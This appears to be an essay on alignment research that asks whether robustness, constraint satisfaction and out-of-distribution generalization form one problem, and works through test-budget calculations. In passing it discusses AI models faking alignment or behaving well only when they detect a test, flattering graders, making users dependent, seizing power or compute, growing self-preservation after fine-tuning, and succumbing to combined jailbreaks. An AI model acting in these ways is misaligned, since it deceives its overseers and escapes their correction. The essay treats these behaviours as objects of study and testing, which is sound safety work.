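Alignment researchers have several schemes for sorting their problems, and an incident like the Claude Mythos 5 attacks would go to different teams depending on the scheme. Under one it would be classed as a harmful side effect, and under another as a problem with robustness or with the model's goals. The choice of scheme matters because the results so far show that robustness, constraint satisfaction and out-of-distribution generalization overlap only partly, rather than being one problem.

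### How researchers have divided the field

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to check often. Learning can also go wrong despite the right objective, because of poor data or a model that is too simple. The paper lists distributional shift (its name for the OOD problem) and safe exploration as separate problems in this third category. For example, a cleaning robot may do harm by using office habits on a factory floor, or by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet while still learning.

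"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not list constraint satisfaction as a separate problem. Choosing the constraints falls under side effects, because designers often want a task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" but specify only the task. Obeying the constraints during learning falls under safe exploration, and obeying them in a new environment falls under distributional shift. The list excludes attacks because the paper is about accidents and treats security as a separate class of problem.

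DeepMind drew the boundaries differently. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each test environment a hidden function that scores what the designers want. If the agent's reward matches that function, a failure is a robustness problem; if not, it is a specification problem. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, which means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system. Their post opened DeepMind's safety research blog (Vika, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, 2018).

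The scheme spread to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, listed adaptation to new conditions, worst-case robustness and safe exploration under robustness. This nearly merges the three properties, as long as the designer has specified the right limits. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same categories. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that builds on these categories, sorts risks into eight types. The largest group of papers it reviewed dealt with noise and outliers.

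Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that robustness to new conditions involves two quantities, whether an agent's capabilities carry over and whether its goal does. In CoinRun, the goal did not carry over. When that happens, greater competence can make matters worse, and the agent may do less harm if its capabilities fail too. A single scale misses this because it treats more robustness as always better.

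Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes separately. A commenter suggested inferring the goal an agent seems to pursue in new conditions, then measuring how much training a fresh agent needs to pursue that goal equally well.

Abram Demski compared two routes to a well-behaved system in an and-or graph, a diagram of which sub-goals together suffice for a larger one. The route through objectives requires a training objective that matches what people want, a model whose own objective matches the training objective, and the competence to pursue that objective under many conditions. The route through generalization requires good behaviour on the training distribution, plus capabilities and an apparent goal that carry over to new conditions. The routes need much the same ingredients, but the first groups the two matches between objectives together, while the second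 groups the model's goal with its competence.

The generalization route does not assume that a model has an internal objective, and it can draw on statistical learning theory. But a model needs information about what people want in new conditions, and training applies the objective only to the training data. Demski therefore relaxed the requirement from generalizing correctly to generalizing acceptably, which roughly means never doing anything terrible.

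One critic objected that a good division should tie each sub-problem to a few parts of the system, such as the training objective or the architecture, so that teams don't undo one another's work. Demski replied that separate goals help researchers find ideas even if the final solution has no parts that correspond to those goals.

### The case for merging

Plaut argues that many safety failures are misgeneralization. Developers would presumably not release a system that did harm in training, so harm after release probably comes from some difference between training and deployment. The argument even covers a model that pretends to be aligned and behaves well only under supervision, because the end of supervision is a distribution shift.

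If all three problems are failures of generalization, an attack would be an unfamiliar input, and a broken constraint would be good behaviour that failed to carry over to new conditions. Researchers can test this account directly by studying behaviour, without having to find a model's hidden goal. The account also suggests a common remedy, which is to detect unfamiliar conditions and then act cautiously.

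Plaut grants several exceptions. Some failures occur in training, where developers may leave them unfixed or miss them because they are rare. Agents that are each safe alone can do harm together, and the technical problems of privacy have little to do with distribution shift. He still sees a significant difference between a system that tries to be safe and fails and one that does not try.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the merger a mathematical form. They describe what people want as a large population $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements. Each has its own loss $\ell$, data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and acceptable threshold $\tau$. The aim is to find the model $h$ that is least likely to violate a requirement drawn at random:

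$$\min_h\ \Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h,x)\big]>\tau\Big].$$

All three properties fit this formula. The threshold acts as a constraint, the distribution can come from a new hospital, and the loss can be the worst case over a perturbation set. The question is then whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets other requirements from the same population.

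Separate thresholds prevent success on one requirement from hiding failure on another. For example, if one driving situation in a thousand is hazardous, model A might have a loss of 0.100 on ordinary roads and 0.9 in hazards, while model B has losses of 0.102 and 0.1. A has the lower average loss, 0.1008 against 0.1020, although it handles hazards far worse. If the loss in hazards must stay below 0.2, A fails however well it does on ordinary roads.

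Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to meet all the training requirements at once, by retraining repeatedly with more weight on the requirements the model still violates. This is a form of boosting, which the reduction by Montasser and colleagues also uses. The proof assumes that some model meets every requirement by a margin and that each round of training nearly finds the best model for that round's weighting of the requirements. The method produces a random choice among several models, so the guarantee applies to their average, not to each model.

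They do not establish when success on the training requirements extends to unseen ones. All their guarantees are also relative to $\mathcal{T}$, the population of requirements, which somebody has to choose. If that population included no requirement about vases, the coffee robot would pass no matter how many vases it broke.

### The case for separating

Designers often need different information for each of the three problems. In robustness, a designer who has written down a perturbation set still needs to find the most damaging change in it, and more computing power can help with that. In out-of-distribution generalization, such as using a model in an unfamiliar hospital, the designer needs data or a description of how the hospital differs. In constraint satisfaction, if nobody has stated a limit, someone must decide what people want.

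*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the last two gaps with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every safe response in the training data is also saferous. A stronger attack under training conditions would not reveal whether the model had learned "safe" or "saferous".

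The problems also differ in how much error people can accept. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples fool it, because it only has to classify enough of the inputs it receives in practice correctly. He hopes the same may hold for AI systems with strange motivations, provided they reject dangerous options whenever these actually arise.

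That argument is much weaker when an opponent selects the cases. If a classifier fails on one image in a million, a user with ordinary photographs may never notice, but an attacker who finds that image can submit it repeatedly. Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas a hospital doesn't change its stain in response to a classifier learning to handle it. A sample of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the next attack, even though a sample of past conditions can be a good guide to similar future ones.

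### Broader training data and failures within the training distribution

In 2026, people on alignment forums debated how far better generalization could go. One proposal was to broaden safety training to include the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, and to vary the settings in which they arise. Its supporters compare this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a fair chance of recognizing one with four, but is more likely to fail with two or six. Designers should therefore ask how far a new case is from the training data, and in which respects.

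Critics replied that it is hard to identify which respects are relevant for text. One critic also believed that Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. If so, the broader training may have partly taught the model how to behave in tests.

Another objection is that alignment often fails within the training distribution. Almost any task rewards intelligence, even if its designers made mistakes, but an honest model may score lower than one that tells its graders what they want to hear. Training then selects the wrong behaviour, so there is no good behaviour to generalize.

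Capable models can also correct factual errors more easily than bad goals. A model that wrongly learned that most logarithms are base 2 will discover the error when its code fails. If it learned to make users depend on it, no code failure will reveal the mistake, and the goal itself may give the model a reason not to change.

Plaut accepts that failures already present in training are an exception, so the disagreement is about how common they are. If they are common, treating alignment as a generalization problem would draw attention away from the quality of the training signal.

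### Generalization without room for mistakes

Carlsmith keeps generalization as the central problem but divides it by how much harm a failure could do. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he describes the main difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a model only where a bad choice would do limited harm, but the model must also behave well where it could escape human control and a failure might be impossible to correct.

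His plan has four steps. Developers must get the model to follow instructions on inputs that are safe to test, and they must make sure it is not faking this. They must then rule out other reasons it might stop following instructions on dangerous inputs, which he calls the science of non-adversarial generalization. Finally, the instructions themselves must forbid seizing power, a step he thinks is comparatively easy.

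Carlsmith separates faking from other failures, and he illustrates why with an imagined model that could press a button for extra computing power. Its developers train it not to, but they have no training data from fans of the Miami Dolphins. They could hold out data from fans of several other football teams, check that the model doesn't press the button with those fans, and reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. The inference fails if the model is deliberately hiding what it will do. It is also weaker if the new situation is unlike anything the developers can test, as a real chance to seize power might be.

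Carlsmith thinks some steps tolerate more error than others. A model that sometimes breaks instructions in training will not necessarily act catastrophically later, but a model that misleads its developers leaves little room for error. He considers preventing such faking the hardest step conceptually.

The opponent in this step is the model itself, and it distorts the evidence instead of altering the input. A chatbot that resists every jailbreak could still behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Research on adversarial robustness therefore covers only part of what Carlsmith treats as adversarial. Recent models increasingly output statements that they may be in a test, which is a practical reason to keep his distinction.

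### Whether work on one part affects another

If two problems belong in the same category, progress on one should usually improve the other. For image classifiers, resistance to attacks barely predicted accuracy on natural shifts. Safe reinforcement-learning agents that stayed within their safety limits on one patient exceeded them on others. However, training language models against covert actions greatly reduced such actions in tasks built by different researchers. The first two results show that DeepMind's robustness category contains problems that can improve independently, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has some support for treating distributional shift and safe exploration as separate problems.

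In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts or training to raise one of 24 traits at a time in three language models, and measured such side effects across all the other traits. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target. A factor analysis of 19 traits found three clusters that accounted for about half of the variation. One of them contained honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

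The side effects did not always follow from what the traits mean. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. The side effects also depended on the training method. Those of fine-tuning on examples correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training in other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning in the same model.

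Some of these changes had little to do with the targeted trait. Even training on data that targeted no trait shifted the models, and one model's traits tended to drift back towards what they were before instruction training. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and none of their training examples showed a trait in isolation. Still, the results give a team that trains one property good reason to measure the others afterwards.

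### Whether the parts share tools

Treating the three as one problem does better by this test. Several methods described earlier repeatedly raise the weight on whichever requirement a model currently violates, whether it concerns ordinary error, performance in another domain or a fairness limit. Worst-case training, which is central to adversarial robustness, can also help when a model has the wrong goal.

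*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers a shift in which few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, but most deployment levels do. If ten training levels out of 10,000 distinguish the goals, they barely affect average reward. An opponent that selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward would keep choosing those ten.

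Shared tools give researchers a reason to read one another's papers, and perhaps to maintain common software. But each problem still requires different information, such as levels where the two goals lead to different behavior.

### Whether a merged benchmark hides a failure

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, tested 39 models with and without jailbreak attacks. None did as well under attack as you would expect from its ordinary safety rating. MLCommons defines the Resilience Gap as the share of acceptable answers on the ordinary test minus the share under attack. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, which a single safety grade would not show.

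Averaging scores can also hide opposite failures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes refusals of harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A combined average could therefore give similar scores to a model that refuses far too much and one that refuses far too little.

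A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation across the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. These three do not correspond to robustness, constraint satisfaction and OOD generalization. One was mainly strictness in refusing, and another, almost unrelated to it, covered TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found too little support for a single safety factor in benchmarks for AI agents. An apparent trade-off between two of its benchmarks disappeared when the comparison included more models, so small samples can make properties look more separate or more unified than they are.

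However, benchmarks with different names may not measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability tended to rank models similarly, but those with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often did not. The paper cautions against attributing this to poorly built benchmarks, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that many safety scores rise with general capability. If all of a team's scores improve together, the reason may only be that the model has become more capable.

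### One test budget, divided in different ways

Suppose a team can afford 4,200 tests of a finished model. It cares about attacks, unfamiliar conditions and rules that are costly to follow, and must choose between one combined suite and three separate ones. A theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua helps compare the options. If the team draws $n$ requirements at random, tests each with $k$ fresh examples and accepts the model only if it passes all of them, it should choose

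$$k\ge\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2},\qquad n\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A model that misses more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements by a margin above $\gamma$ then passes with probability at most $\delta$. For a margin of 10 percentage points, each requirement needs 35 tests, so the budget covers 120 requirements. With $\delta=5\%$, passing rules out violations above that margin on more than 5% of the population of requirements.

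If the combined suite draws equally from all three areas, those violations could all be in one area and make up 15% of it. Three separate suites of 40 requirements each give the same 15% bound per area and, if the model must pass every test, the same 5% bound overall. Splitting the budget equally therefore weakens neither bound in this calculation.

The combined suite does worse if its requirements come from whatever data are easiest to collect. If only 2% of the requirements concern attacks, a model that narrowly fails all of those and passes everything else could be accepted up to 30% of the time. Even if the tests exposed every failing requirement they included, the model would be accepted 9% of the time because the suite would contain no attacks. A single average score could also hide the problem in an evenly balanced suite, because scores of 95%, 95% and 50% have the same average as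 three scores of 80%.

Separate suites also let the team set different tolerances. For a rule that the model must never break, a 10-point margin is too loose. Sixty-nine tests, with no violations allowed, have about an even chance of catching a model that breaks the rule 1% of the time. A third of the budget then covers 20 such rules, and the bound for that area rises from 15% to 30% of the rules. The team can accept that trade only for strict rules.

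Three separate test suites would miss failures that occur only when challenges are combined. Language models have resisted several attacks individually but failed when someone combined them. Image classifiers that resisted attacks on wildlife-camera photos from familiar places lost almost all of that resistance on photos from new places. Neither a suite of attacks in familiar settings nor a suite of ordinary inputs in new settings would detect that loss.

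The team could instead cross the three conditions. Each requirement would be tested with or without an attack, in familiar or unfamiliar settings, and with or without a reward for breaking the rule, giving eight combinations of 15 requirements each. The table shows the largest share of violations that each design could leave undetected by the 5% standard.

| Design | Overall | Within each area | Within each combination |
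|---|---|---|---|
| One suite, equal mix | 5% | 15% | not tested |
| Three equal suites | 5% | 15% | not tested |
| Crossed suite | 5% | 10% | 40% |

The crossed suite does better within each area because half of its requirements involve an attack, half involve new conditions and half involve a burdensome rule. Its bound for any one combination is weak, but the suite would probably reveal a large failure there. The team could then spend its next budget on that combination.

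The calculation assumes that the requirements come from a fixed population and that the model does not change after the test. New attacks violate the first assumption, so the team should reserve some of its budget for people who try to break this particular model. If developers use the results to retrain the model, they need fresh requirements for the next test. They must also keep looking for requirements that nobody has written down, because none of the three designs can test those.
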